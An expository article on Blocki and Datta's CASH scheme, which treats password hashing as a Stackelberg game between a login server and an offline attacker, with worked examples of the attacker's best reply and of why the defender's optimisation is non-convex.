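# Computing the Stackelberg equilibrium of a password-defence game: why it is hard and which tractable problems are solved instead

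## Stolen password hashes and games in which one side commits first

A Stackelberg game has two players. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees that commitment before responding. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 to study competing firms, and security researchers later applied it to problems such as scheduling airport patrols (Kroer 2022, *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*). In *CASH* (2018, first version 2015), Blocki and Datta model password storage as a Stackelberg game. The leader is a login server, whose operator decides how much computing work each password check should take. The follower is a thief who has copied the server's password file and decides how many guesses are worth making. Blocki and Datta knew of no fast algorithm for the game's Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of the leader's best commitment and the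 follower's response to it, and they solved a related problem instead.

### How servers store passwords

When a user registers, a well-run server hashes the password and stores the result instead of the password itself. At each login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the two hashes. A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, so a stolen copy of the stored hashes does not directly reveal any password.

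The thief can still guess passwords in an offline attack, by hashing a likely password on private machines, comparing the result with the stolen file, and then trying the next candidate. Someone who types guesses into the login page is much easier to stop, because the server can lock the account after a few failures. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the password rules of the US standards agency NIST, requires servers to limit failed attempts in this way. A thief who already has the file is limited only by how much money and machine time they are willing to use.

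Thefts of password hashes are still common. Abdullahi's *Todoist Breach Exposes Legacy Password Hashes* (2026) reports that a breach at the to-do-list service in November 2026 exposed old password hashes of about 6% of its users. Two months earlier, AhaSlides' *Security Incident Notice* (2026) told every account holder on the company's main site that an intruder had taken their hashed passwords and that brute force could still recover weak or common passwords.

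Servers add a salt to each password before hashing it. A salt is a random string, different for each account, which the server stores in plain text beside the hash. Salts stop a thief from attacking all accounts at once. If a file holds 500 unsalted hashes, the thief can hash a guess once and compare the result with all 500. With salts, the thief has to hash the same guess again for nearly every account. Salts also make lists of hashes prepared in advance useless, since each list would have to cover every possible salt. But a salt does not protect a single account from a thief who concentrates on it, because the thief can read the salt along with the hash.

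### Key stretching

The server can make each guess take more computation by using a slower hash, a technique called key stretching. In its simplest form, the server applies the hash function k times, feeding each output back in as the next input, and stores k with the salt and the final hash. Each guess then takes k evaluations of the function instead of one, and so does each honest login. Doubling k therefore doubles both the thief's work per guess and the server's work per login.

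Official advice assumes this trade-off. NIST recommends a cost factor as high as is practical without harming the server's performance. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, suggests that an extra quarter of a second per login may be acceptable.

A thief may pay much less than the server for each hash evaluation. According to Blocki and Datta, custom chips can compute SHA-256, a widely used fast hash, for roughly a millionth of what it costs on ordinary hardware. Designers responded with memory-hard functions such as Argon2, which need so much memory that custom chips save little money. The server must still choose how expensive to make each hash, because a more expensive setting also raises the cost of every login.

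*Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (Tippe and Berner, 2025) estimates how much protection a more expensive hash gives. It derives the price of a guess from the economics of cryptocurrency mining, then uses passwords of eight or more characters from a 2009 leak at the site RockYou to simulate an attacker who spends a fixed sum on each account. The figures below are for one dollar per account. The number of guesses is one dollar divided by the price of a guess, and the price in the middle row follows from the paper's rule that cost scales with memory.

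| Hash | Price of one guess | Guesses for $1 | Passwords cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | $7.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 99.83% |
| Argon2 with 46 MiB of memory | $6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 98.81% |
| Argon2 with 2048 MiB of memory | $2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 96.89% |

A price nearly four million times higher protects about three more accounts in a hundred, because most of these passwords are guessed within the first few million or billion attempts. The simulated thief is very efficient, though. When Tippe and Berner calculated the cost from the electricity that ordinary processors use, it was more than 100,000 times higher than the cost calculated from mining. On an artificial set in which they doubled every password's estimated strength in bits, the 46 MiB setting cut the share cracked by 42.5% compared with SHA-256. Stretching therefore matters most for passwords of middling strength,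 where a higher price can make finding the password cost more than the thief will pay.

### Pepper

Adding a second, secret salt can make the thief's computing work less dependent on the server's. Manber (1994) proposed this in *A Simple Scheme to Make Passwords Based on One-Way Functions Much Harder*, which *Computers & Security* published in 1996. The server draws the secret salt at random from a small range, mixes it into the password, hashes the result, and then discards the salt. To check a password later, the server has to try the possible salts one after another, and the thief has to do the same for every guess.

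Manber argued for the scheme on the grounds that a thief has to test many more passwords than a user does. If checking one password takes half a second, a user hardly notices, but a thief with an equally fast machine needs about seven hours to test a 50,000-word dictionary against one account. On the computers in Manber's department, half a second allowed for between 100 and 1000 secret values. But a slower ordinary hash would produce the same delays for both sides, so this argument alone does not distinguish the scheme from key stretching.

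Blocki and Datta point to a different advantage of the secret value, which they call "pepper". A server that tries the m possible values in order can stop as soon as one matches. If all m values are equally likely, accepting a correct password takes (m + 1)/2 hashes on average, whereas rejecting a wrong one always takes m. Most logins are correct and most of a thief's guesses are wrong, so it is mainly the thief who must compute all m hashes. With m = 9, for example, a correct login takes 5 hashes on average and a complete test of a wrong guess takes 9. If plain key stretching used 5 hashes per login, the thief would also need only 5 per guess.

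(The word has a second meaning in current practice. In Whited's draft a pepper is a secret that the server keeps in a separate store and may reuse for many accounts. NIST recommends a separately stored secret key for a similar purpose. Such a secret protects the hashes only as long as the thief does not steal it too. Manber's value exists nowhere after registration.)

If all values are equally likely, the advantage stays below a factor of two, however large m is. The server could do better by favouring small values if the thief tested every guess completely. Suppose m is 17, and the server draws the value 1 with probability 9/17 and each of the other sixteen values with probability 1/34. A correct login still takes 5 hashes on average, and a complete test of a wrong guess now takes 17. But a thief who knows these probabilities will try only the value 1, computing one hash per guess and still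 recognising the right password more than half the time. The best probabilities for the server therefore depend on how the thief will respond to them. Blocki and Datta's scheme CASH, which lets the probabilities differ, starts from this problem.

### Leaders and followers

The operator moves first, fixing the probabilities when users register, and cannot change them for hashes that someone has already stolen. The thief, who has the server's code as well as its file, knows the probabilities but not the value drawn for any particular account. This meets the two conditions that *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) sets for a Stackelberg model: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving.

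Conitzer illustrates the value of commitment with a game small enough to solve by hand. The leader picks row U or D, and the follower picks column L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players move at the same time. The leader does better with U whatever the follower does, getting 1 instead of 0 against L and 3 instead of 2 against R. The follower can work this out and picks L, so each player gets 1. U and L form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

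If the leader moves first and commits to D, the follower's best reply (the one that gives the follower the highest payoff) is R, and the leader gets 2. A mere promise to play D would not work, because the follower knows the leader would gain by switching back to U.

The leader can do better still by committing to a random mixture of the two rows. Let p be the probability of D. The follower expects 1 − p from L and p from R, and so replies R whenever p is more than one half. Against R the leader expects

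3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p,

which shrinks as p grows. The leader therefore wants p to be as small as possible while the follower still prefers R. With p = 0.51 the leader gets 2.49. With p at exactly one half the follower is indifferent between the columns. If the follower then picks R, the leader gets 2.5, two and a half times the Nash payoff. If the follower picks L, the leader gets only 0.5.

Most work on these games assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and calls the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption is partly a convenience, because under the opposite rule the leader could get as close to 2.5 as desired without reaching it, so no best commitment would exist. Under the favourable rule, one always exists in a finite game, and Kroer gives a short proof that the leader's payoff is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. The leader can always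 commit to the strategy from the best Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best reply, and the follower switches only to another best reply that is better for the leader. The proof requires that the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, since a player who has to commit to a single move in rock-paper-scissors loses.

The follower must see the mixture but not its outcome. If the leader tossed a coin and showed the follower which row had come up, the follower would respond to each row separately, and the leader could get at most 2. A server that stored each account's secret value next to the salt would lose its advantage in the same way.

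### Convexity, linear programs and hardness

Finding the best commitment is an optimisation problem, and some optimisation problems are much harder to solve than others. Convex problems are the easiest large family. A problem of minimising some quantity, called the objective, is convex if any weighted average of two allowed points is also allowed, and the objective there is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at the two points. In a convex problem, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, so a computer can find the optimum by repeatedly taking steps that lower the objective.

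In the two-by-two game, minimising the leader's loss, defined as the negative of its payoff, is not a convex problem. The payoff is 1 − p when p is below one half and, with ties broken in the leader's favour, 3 − p from one half upwards. The leader gets 1 at p = 0 and 2.5 at p = 0.5, an average of 1.75, but only 0.75 at the midpoint, p = 0.25. The loss at the midpoint is therefore higher than the average of the losses at the two endpoints, whereas a convex function would have a midpoint value no higher than that average. A search that starts at p = 0 and moves in small steps stops there with a payoff of 1, because every small step lowers the payoff, and misses the 2.5 at p = 0.5.

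The difficulty arises at the single point where the follower switches columns. On either side of that point, the payoff is a straight line. If the leader considers only values of p that make R a best reply, it maximises 3 − p with p between 0.5 and 1, which is a linear program. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and every linear program is convex. Solving one such program for each possible reply is enough to solve small games of this kind.

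Linear programs are also solvable in polynomial time, as Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it has such an algorithm, because the alternative is often exponential growth. For example, a leader who tries every mixture whose probabilities are whole percentages has 101 mixtures to try with two actions and about 4.3 trillion with ten, and the best of them may still fall short of the true optimum.

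The usual evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is a proof that it is NP-hard. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hardness does not by itself rule out a fast algorithm, though Conitzer notes that researchers generally stop looking for one after such a proof. It is also a much stronger finding than non-convexity, since the two-by-two game is not convex but can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic.

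## Writing down the password game and computing the attacker's best reply

In CASH, the server draws a secret whole number t between 1 and m for each account, called the running-time value because it sets how long a correct login takes. The operator chooses the probabilities q₁, …, qₘ of the possible values and the cost k of computing one hash. To judge a choice, the operator needs to know how many passwords an attacker would crack in reply. Blocki and Datta can quickly compute the attacker's reply to any given q and k.

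### Creating an account and logging in

To create an account, the server:

1. picks a random salt;
2. draws t according to the probabilities q;
3. hashes the password, the salt and t together, at cost k;
4. stores the username, the salt, k and the hash, and throws t away.

At login the server looks up the record and tries the values 1, 2, 3 and so on with the typed password, stopping at the first match, as in Manber's scheme. The server's work is therefore t·k for a correct login and m·k for a wrong one.

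The server saves work by trying the most likely value first, so Blocki and Datta number the values in that order, with q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ qₘ. The numbers are only labels, so this ordering doesn't exclude any useful distribution.

Users sometimes mistype. If a is the share of logins with the correct password, the server's average cost per login is

(1 − a)·m·k + a·k·(q₁ + 2q₂ + … + m·qₘ),

and the operator must keep this at or below a cap, C_max. Suppose m is 5 and the probabilities are 9/16, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16. The average value of t is then 2. If nobody mistypes, a correct login costs 2k on average, so a cap of 1 allows k = 1/2, and an attacker who tests a wrong password completely pays 2.5. (Costs here are multiples of the cap, which is why k can be a fraction.)

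Typing errors reduce that advantage. If one login in ten is wrong, the average cost rises to 2.3k, k has to fall to about 0.43, and a complete test of a wrong password costs 2.17. If every login is wrong, k falls to 0.2 and a complete test costs 1, the same as an ordinary hash.

### What a guess is worth

The model assumes that the attacker knows how popular each password is, in addition to knowing k, q and the salts. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random user chose the i-th most popular password. Real attackers approximate these probabilities with lists from earlier leaks and with cracking software.

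A profit-seeking attacker assigns the same value v to every cracked password and maximises the expected reward minus the expected cost of guessing. *Cost-Asymmetric Memory Hard Password Hashing* (Bai, Blocki and Ameri, 2022) cites black-market prices of $4 to $30 for a typical password and about $1 for a Yahoo email password. Blocki and Datta suggest a millionth of a dollar as a typical C_max, so a $4 password would be worth four million times the cost of a login.

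A guess, from here on, is a pair (i, t). The attacker hashes password i with the account's salt and the value t, at cost k, and compares the result with the stolen hash. The server draws t without regard to the password, so the guess is right with probability pᵢqₜ. The attacker can take the pairs in any order and does not have to finish with one password before starting on the next. (In the later scheme of Bai and colleagues, trying a large value means computing all the smaller ones first, and finding the best reply can itself be hard.)

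The attacker does best by guessing passwords in order from most to least likely. Bai and Blocki (2021), in *DAHash*, prove a more general result for a scheme in which some passwords cost more to hash than others, where the attacker should rank passwords by probability divided by cost. Every guess in CASH costs k, so only the probabilities matter. The proof works by swapping neighbouring guesses when the less likely one comes first. If the attacker plans to make both guesses, the swap leaves the overall chance of success unchanged but makes the first guess more likely to succeed, which would save the cost of the second. If the attacker plans to stop between the two, the swap raises the chance of success at no extra cost.

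What remains is the guess limit B, the number of guesses the attacker makes on one account before giving up. Write r(j) for the probability that the j-th guess in this order is right, and λ(B) for the sum r(1) + … + r(B), which is the chance of cracking the password within B guesses. The expected reward is v·λ(B). The attacker always pays for the first guess, but pays for the j-th only if the first j − 1 have failed, which happens with probability 1 − λ(j − 1). The attacker's utility, meaning expected profit, is therefore

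U(B) = v·λ(B) − k·[1 + (1 − λ(1)) + … + (1 − λ(B − 1))].

Subtracting U(B − 1) gives the value of one more guess:

U(B) − U(B − 1) = v·r(B) − k·(1 − λ(B − 1)).

This is positive when v times r(B)/(1 − λ(B − 1)) is greater than k. The fraction is the probability that guess B is right, given that all earlier guesses were wrong.

### Finding the best guess limit

The attacker may do better by continuing past the first unprofitable guess, because a later guess can be worth more than an earlier one. Each failed guess rules out a possibility and makes those that remain more likely. As the attacker works down the list, r(B) falls, but so does 1 − λ(B − 1), so the fraction can go down and then up again.

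Blocki and Datta's example has two passwords, "123456", which two thirds of users choose, and "iloveyou", which the rest choose. With an ordinary hash of cost 1 and an attacker with v = 1.4, the first guess earns 1.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.93 on average and costs 1, a loss of about 0.07. If it fails, the password must be "iloveyou", so a second guess earns 1.4 and costs another 1. This gain of 0.4 occurs in a third of cases and adds about 0.13 on average, so the two guesses together earn about 0.07. The attacker's best reply is therefore to try "123456" and then, if it fails, "iloveyou", which cracks every account, although an attacker who considered only the first guess would not attack.

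The algorithm therefore has to go through the whole list, but it can skip limits that fall inside a block of equally likely guesses, because the attacker never stops partway through one. Within a block, r(B) stays the same while 1 − λ(B − 1) shrinks, so each guess is worth k·r(B) more than the one before. If one guess in the block is worth making, so is the next. Bai and Blocki prove the same result for their own scheme.

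In large files of real passwords, many passwords have the same number of users. The RockYou leak, for example, holds about 14.3 million distinct passwords, or 715 million pairs when m = 50, but Blocki and Datta can sort them all into 2,040 classes of equally likely passwords. With n′ classes, the best-reply algorithm runs as follows.

1. For every class and every value t, record the probability of a single guess and the number of passwords in the class. This gives m·n′ blocks.
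2. Sort the blocks from the most likely guess to the least likely.
3. Go through the sorted list, adding each block to running totals for the chance of success and the utility.
4. Whenever the utility is higher than the best so far, remember it together with the chance of success. The starting value is 0, which an attacker gets by not attacking.
5. At the end of the list, return the chance of success that goes with the best utility.

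Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time is O(mn′ log mn′). With 2,040 classes and 50 values there are 102,000 blocks, which an ordinary computer sorts almost instantly.

Step 3 needs the value of a whole block at once. If the block has c guesses, each right with probability r, it adds v·c·r to the expected reward. If λ is the chance of success once the attacker has finished the block, the block adds

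k·[c·(1 − λ) + r·c·(c + 1)/2]

to the expected cost. The first term covers the accounts that are still uncracked at the end of the block, for which the attacker pays for all c guesses. The second covers those that fall during the block, after (c + 1)/2 guesses on average. Accounts that fell earlier add nothing.

### Two passwords and five values

The same two passwords show how the attacker's best reply depends on q. Blocki and Datta compare three ways for a server to use an average of C_max = 1 unit of computation per login when nobody mistypes: an ordinary hash that takes 1 unit, a uniform q, and the uneven five-value distribution above with k = 1/2.

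With the uneven distribution there are ten possible guesses. The most likely is "123456" with the value 1, which is right with probability 2/3 × 9/16 = 3/8. The second is "iloveyou" with the value 1, at 3/16. The rest are a block of three guesses at 1/12 each ("123456" with the values 2, 3 and 4), a block of four at 1/24 each, and a last guess at 1/48. The attacker only needs to consider the limits 0, 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10.

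| Guess limit B | Passwords cracked | Utility at v = 5/3 | Utility at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 56.25% | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 81.25% | 0.010 | 0.281 |
| 9 | 97.9% | 0.038 | 0.365 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.396 |

At v = 5/3 the attacker does equally well with a limit of one guess or two, and worse with any other limit. The server loses 3/8 of its passwords if the attacker picks one guess and 9/16 if the attacker picks two. Blocki and Datta also print v = 5/2 for this case, but they must have meant 5/3, because at 5/2 the attacker would earn about 0.59 from two guesses and 0.90 from all ten, and so would crack every password.

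The last column shows again why the scan has to continue past a loss. At v = 2 the third guess loses the attacker about 0.05 and the fourth also loses a little, but the best reply is still to make all ten guesses. A scan that stopped at the first loss would return two guesses and predict that 56% of passwords are cracked.

The printed pseudocode for the algorithm (Algorithm 7 in Blocki and Datta's paper) gives a wrong answer in the same case. It replaces the running chance of success with each new block's probability instead of adding the two. Each later guess then appears to cost the full k, as though no earlier guess could have succeeded. At v = 2 the printed version would stop at one guess and report a loss of 37.5%, when the true loss is 100%. The accompanying proof treats the quantity as a running total, so the error is probably a slip in the write-up, but anyone implementing the printed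 version needs to correct it.

A uniform distribution over five values has an average of 3, so the cap allows k = 1/3. The ten guesses then form two blocks of five, one for each password. An attacker willing to make all ten expects to pay 14/9, or about 1.56, and so attacks when v is above that. Stopping after "123456" is never the best reply. Under the ordinary hash, the threshold is lower, at 4/3. The next table gives the share of passwords that the server loses under each scheme.

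| Value v | Ordinary hash | Uniform, five values | Uneven, five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 100% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 1.7 | 100% | 100% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using more values helps the uniform scheme a little. With m values its threshold is 1 + 2m/(3(m + 1)), which approaches 5/3 as m grows but never reaches it. A uniform server therefore loses every password at v = 5/3, whatever m it chooses, while the uneven one keeps at least 7/16 of them.

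Which distribution the operator should prefer depends on v, which the operator can only estimate. Under the uneven distribution, the first guess is attractive because a single hash cracks three accounts in eight, so the attacker already cracks some passwords at v = 1.4, but none under the uniform distribution. However, the guesses left after the first one or two are poor under the uneven distribution, so for moderate v the attacker gives up at that point.

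### When two replies are equally good

At the tie, v = 5/3, the second guess brings in exactly as much as it costs, so the attacker's profit is 0.125 with or without it, but making it raises the server's loss by half. In a zero-sum game, two replies that are equal for the follower are also equal for the leader, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The password game is not zero-sum because the attacker pays for guesses and the server gets no benefit from that payment.

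Under the usual convention, which gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks ties in the server's favour, and the loss is 3/8. Blocki and Datta's algorithm follows this convention without stating it. It replaces the best limit so far only when a later one gives strictly more profit, so it keeps the smallest of several tied limits.

A common justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the server's favour is that the leader can shift its probabilities by a tiny amount so that the follower strictly prefers one of the tied replies. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) gives this justification for a different security game, and it also works in the password example. If the server moves one percentage point of probability from the value 1 to the value 2, the average value rises to 2.01, and k has to fall to about 0.4975 to stay under the cap. The second guess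 now loses the attacker about 0.007, so the attacker stops after the first, which cracks 36.8% of accounts. This is slightly better for the server than the 37.5% under the tie-breaking convention, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties.

The answer does not hold for every game, because the leader cannot always make the reply it wants strictly best. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) constructs a game in which a defender with one guard and four fixed patrol schedules protects four targets. With ties broken in the defender's favour, the best commitment is worth −1/3. But every small change to it sends the attacker to a target that is worse for the defender, and the most the defender can secure nearby is just under −2/3. A very different mixture of patrols secures almost −1/2. Because the schedules are fixed, the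 defender cannot make one target more tempting without changing the protection of others. A password server also works under constraints (the cap and the link between q and k), so it is safer to check each tie, as above, than to assume that a small shift will always help.

Ties like this are common at an optimum. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, consider finite games in which the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that, with probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which either uses no randomness or leaves the follower with another best reply that gives the leader less. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, for example, the leader does best at p = 1/2, exactly where the follower becomes indifferent. The theorem does not directly cover the password game, because the server's payoff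 there depends on the attacker's success rather than being drawn at random. Ties still arise for the same reason, since the leader's best commitment is often at the point where the follower would switch replies.

For a real operator, the larger danger is a wrong estimate of v. A server that used the original five-value distribution for an attacker with v = 5/3 would lose 56.25% of its passwords instead of 37.5% if the true value were 1.7, only 2% higher. The version with one percentage point moved gives some margin, since the attacker does not benefit from the second guess until v reaches about 1.706.

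## Finding where the defender's problem stops being convex

An operator who can compute the attacker's reply to any q and k could try many combinations and keep the one that loses the fewest passwords. To be certain of finding the best combination, the operator must solve an optimisation problem that Blocki and Datta call Optimization Goal 1 and describe as "inherently non-convex".

### Optimization Goal 1

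The inputs are the password probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the server's estimate of v, the cap C_max, the number of values m, and the share a of logins with the correct password. The server chooses q and k to minimise the share of passwords cracked,

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(B*),

subject to five constraints:

1. 1 ≥ q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ qₘ ≥ 0;
2. q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ = 1;
3. (1 − a)·m·k + a·k·(q₁ + 2q₂ + … + m·qₘ) ≤ C_max;
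4. r(1), …, r(mn) are the products pᵢqₜ, sorted from largest to smallest;
5. U(B*) ≥ U(B) for every B from 0 to mn.

Constraints 1 and 2 make q a probability distribution sorted from most to least likely. Constraint 3 keeps the average login within the cap. Constraint 4 puts the attacker's guesses in order, and constraint 5 makes B* a best reply. Without constraint 5, the minimisation could set B* to 0, which would mean that no passwords are cracked. For the RockYou passwords with m = 50, constraint 5 stands for about 715 million inequalities.

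The paper omits B* from its list of variables, so it does not specify which limit applies when several tie. The natural reading is that it follows the usual convention of breaking ties in the server's favour, which the 2025 text *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* calls the optimistic approach.

This is a bilevel program, meaning that its constraints include a second optimisation problem. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) calls such programs intrinsically non-convex, even when the follower's own problem is convex, because of how the follower's reply depends on the leader's decision. Blocki and Datta attribute the non-convexity of the defender's problem to the combination of constraints 4 and 5. They explain this only in a footnote, where they write out constraint 5 and note that the r(j) depend on the sorting. The analysis and examples below are calculations from their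 definitions, not results from their paper.

### What remains convex

When k is fixed, constraints 1 to 3 are linear in q, so any weighted average of two allowed distributions is also allowed.

Let F_B(q) be the sum of the B largest products pᵢqₜ, which is the chance of success λ(B) as a function of q. This function is convex. For any particular set of B guesses, the chance of success is a sum of terms pᵢqₜ with fixed pᵢ, so it is linear in q, and F_B(q) is the largest of these sums. At any weighted average of two distributions, each set's chance of success is the same weighted average of its chances at the two distributions. Neither of those chances can be higher than F_B at the same distribution, so F_B at the weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values at the two distributions.

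Rearranging the attacker's utility gives

U(B) = v·F_B + k·(F₀ + F₁ + … + F_{B−1}) − k·B,

where F₀ = 0. This adds convex functions with positive weights and subtracts a constant, so U(B) is convex in q as well. So is the attacker's profit under the best reply, which is the largest of the U(B). A server that wanted to minimise the attacker's profit would therefore have a convex problem to solve, as long as k stayed fixed.

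The server's objective in Goal 1 is instead to minimise the number of cracked passwords, and the attacker's profit matters only because it determines B*. Constraint 5 requires U(B) − U(B*) to be at most zero. The distributions meeting this constraint would form a convex set if the difference were convex, but a difference of two convex functions need not be. For example, 1 and x² are both convex, but 1 − x² is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 and positive at x = 0.

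### One password and three values

Constraint 4 has no effect if every user has the same password, because the attacker then only has to find t, the products are q₁, q₂ and q₃, and constraint 1 already puts them in order. Let m = 3, k = 1 and v = 1.4, with a cap of 1.44 and no typing errors. The middle row of the table is the average of the other two.

| Distribution q | Average login cost | U(1) | U(2) | U(3) | Best limit | Cracked |
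|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.58, 0.40, 0.02) | 1.44 | −0.188 | −0.048 | −0.040 | 0 | 0% |
| (0.69, 0.25, 0.06) | 1.37 | −0.034 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 3 | 100% |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 1.30 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 1 | 80% |

The server loses 100% at the midpoint, so its loss is not convex. A convex loss would be at most 40% there, the average of 0% and 80% at the two ends. The attacker's profit is consistent with convexity, since it is 0.03 at the midpoint and averages 0.06 at the two ends.

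Under the first distribution, the attacker would lose by guessing, however many guesses they made. Under the last, the first guess is profitable, but making the other two as well would reduce the attacker's gain. At the midpoint, the first guess loses the attacker 0.034, but the second adds 0.040 and the third 0.024, so the attacker makes all three.

Measuring the loss on a different scale would not make the problem convex. In a convex problem, the distributions that keep the loss at or below any given level form a convex set. Here, the set of distributions under which the defender loses at most 80% contains both endpoints but not their midpoint. Replacing the loss with its square, or with any other increasing function of it, leaves these sets unchanged.

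The sorting plays no part here, so constraint 5 alone can make the problem non-convex, because the attacker's limit jumps from one whole number to another as q changes and the loss jumps with it.

This small game is still easy to solve. With one password, F_B is q₁ + … + q_B, so every utility is linear in q, and the distributions that make a given limit a best reply form a polygon. Measured by area, the attacker's best reply is to stay away for about a sixth of the distributions that the cap allows, to stop after one guess for another eighth, and to try all three values for the remaining 71%.

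*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in finite games. Flat boundaries divide the leader's strategies into best-response regions, and the leader's payoff is linear inside each region but can jump between them. Solving one linear program per region is therefore enough to find the leader's best strategy, as in Conitzer's two-by-two game. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) explains this method for finite games in general. With one password and a fixed k, the server needs at most m + 1 linear programs, one for each possible limit.

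### Several passwords and the order of guesses

With more than one password, the regions themselves can be non-convex. Suppose 60% of users choose "123456", 20% choose "iloveyou", and the rest are spread evenly over 200 other passwords. Let m = 2, k = 1 and v = 3, and set the cap to 1.5, which allows every q.

The attacker's first guess is always "123456" with the value 1. The second is either "123456" with the value 2, which is right with probability 0.6(1 − q₁), or "iloveyou" with the value 1, which is right with probability 0.2q₁. The two are equally likely at q₁ = 0.75. F₁ is 0.6q₁ and F₂ is the larger of 0.6 and 0.8q₁, so the second guess is worth

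U(2) − U(1) = max(0.8 − 1.2q₁, 1.2q₁ − 1).

As q₁ rises, this falls and then rises again. It is positive when q₁ is below 2/3 or above 5/6, and negative in between.

| q₁ | Most likely second guess | Value of second guess | Best limit | Cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "123456" with value 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.75 | either (tied) | −0.1 | 1 | 45% |
| 1.00 | "iloveyou" with value 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 80% |

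A limit of two guesses is the best reply at both ends but not at the midpoint, so the region for that limit has two separate pieces. In one, the attacker tries both values for "123456", and in the other, the value 1 for both popular passwords. A single linear program cannot cover both pieces, because its allowed points form a convex set.

The r(j) cause a similar problem if the server treats them as variables, as the paper does. The sorted list begins 0.3, 0.3 at q₁ = 0.5 and 0.6, 0.2 at q₁ = 1. The average of the two lists begins 0.45, 0.25, but the true list at q₁ = 0.75 begins 0.45, 0.15, so the average violates constraint 4. Writing the problem with F_B instead of the r(j) avoids this difficulty, but the separate pieces remain.

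The server could recover convex regions by treating each order of guesses separately. While the order stays the same, every F_B is linear in q, so each combination of an order and a limit needs one linear program. However, the number of orders grows quickly with the number of passwords. Any order must put a more popular password before a less popular one with the same value, and a more likely value before a less likely one for the same password. With five values, at most 42 orders meet both conditions for two passwords, and at most 6,006 do for three. A real password file has millions of passwords.

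### Choosing the hash cost as well

Under Goal 1, the server also chooses k, and constraint 3 multiplies k by q. Suppose m = 5, the cap is 1, and nobody mistypes. The server can draw t uniformly with k = 1/3, or always use t = 1 with k = 1. Either choice makes the average work per login exactly 1. Halfway between them, k is 2/3 and the average t is 2, so the average work is 4/3. This exceeds the cap, so the feasible set is not convex.

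A change of variable can make the cap linear. With w = 1/k, constraint 3 becomes

(1 − a)·m + a·(q₁ + 2q₂ + … + m·qₘ) ≤ C_max·w.

But dividing the attacker's utility by k gives

v·w·F_B + F₀ + F₁ + … + F_{B−1} − B,

which now multiplies w by F_B. The product has only moved from constraint 3 to constraint 5.

The server could also remove k from the problem. For a given q, raising k never increases the loss, because further guesses cost the attacker more and bring the same reward. The server can therefore always set k as high as the cap allows, which makes k a function of q. However, the attacker's utilities are then no longer linear in q, even with a single password, so the straight boundaries between regions can become curved.

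In practice, k is easier to handle than the attacker's reply because it is a single number. The server can try a list of values for k, look for the best q for each, and keep the best result. Blocki and Datta handle k this way in their substitute problem.

### What happens to a local search

In the one-password game, suppose a local search, which takes only small steps that lower the loss, starts from (0.69, 0.25, 0.06), where the attacker makes all three guesses and the defender loses 100%. Making all three guesses beats the attacker's next best reply by 0.024, so a small enough change to q does not change the attacker's choice. Every nearby distribution therefore also loses 100%, and the search stops at its starting point, even though (0.58, 0.40, 0.02) loses nothing.

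The game with 202 passwords has a similar flat stretch at Manber's uniform distribution, an obvious starting point for a search. As q₁ rises from 0.5, the loss stays at 60% until q₁ reaches 2/3, where the attacker becomes indifferent about making the second guess. With ties broken in the server's favour, the loss drops there to 40%, the lowest possible with k = 1, and then climbs again. A search that takes small steps from the uniform distribution never finds the drop.

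The best distribution can also be very close to a much worse one. Suppose the cap in the one-password game is 1.35 instead of 1.44, with k still 1. Trying all three values costs the attacker, on average, as much as a correct login costs the server, so the attacker can now always earn at least 0.05 and never stays away. The server's best choice is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), which loses 75% of passwords. The attacker then earns 0.05 either by stopping after one guess or by trying all three values. If the server moves one percentage point of probability from the value 3 to the value 2, the attacker earns 0.06 by trying all three, and the server loses every password.

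Bulinski and colleagues give some reason to expect large drops of this kind in finite games. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's uniformly between −W and W. When W is large, the probability that the best commitment is random and has a drop of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W. Like their result on ties, this one does not directly cover the password game.

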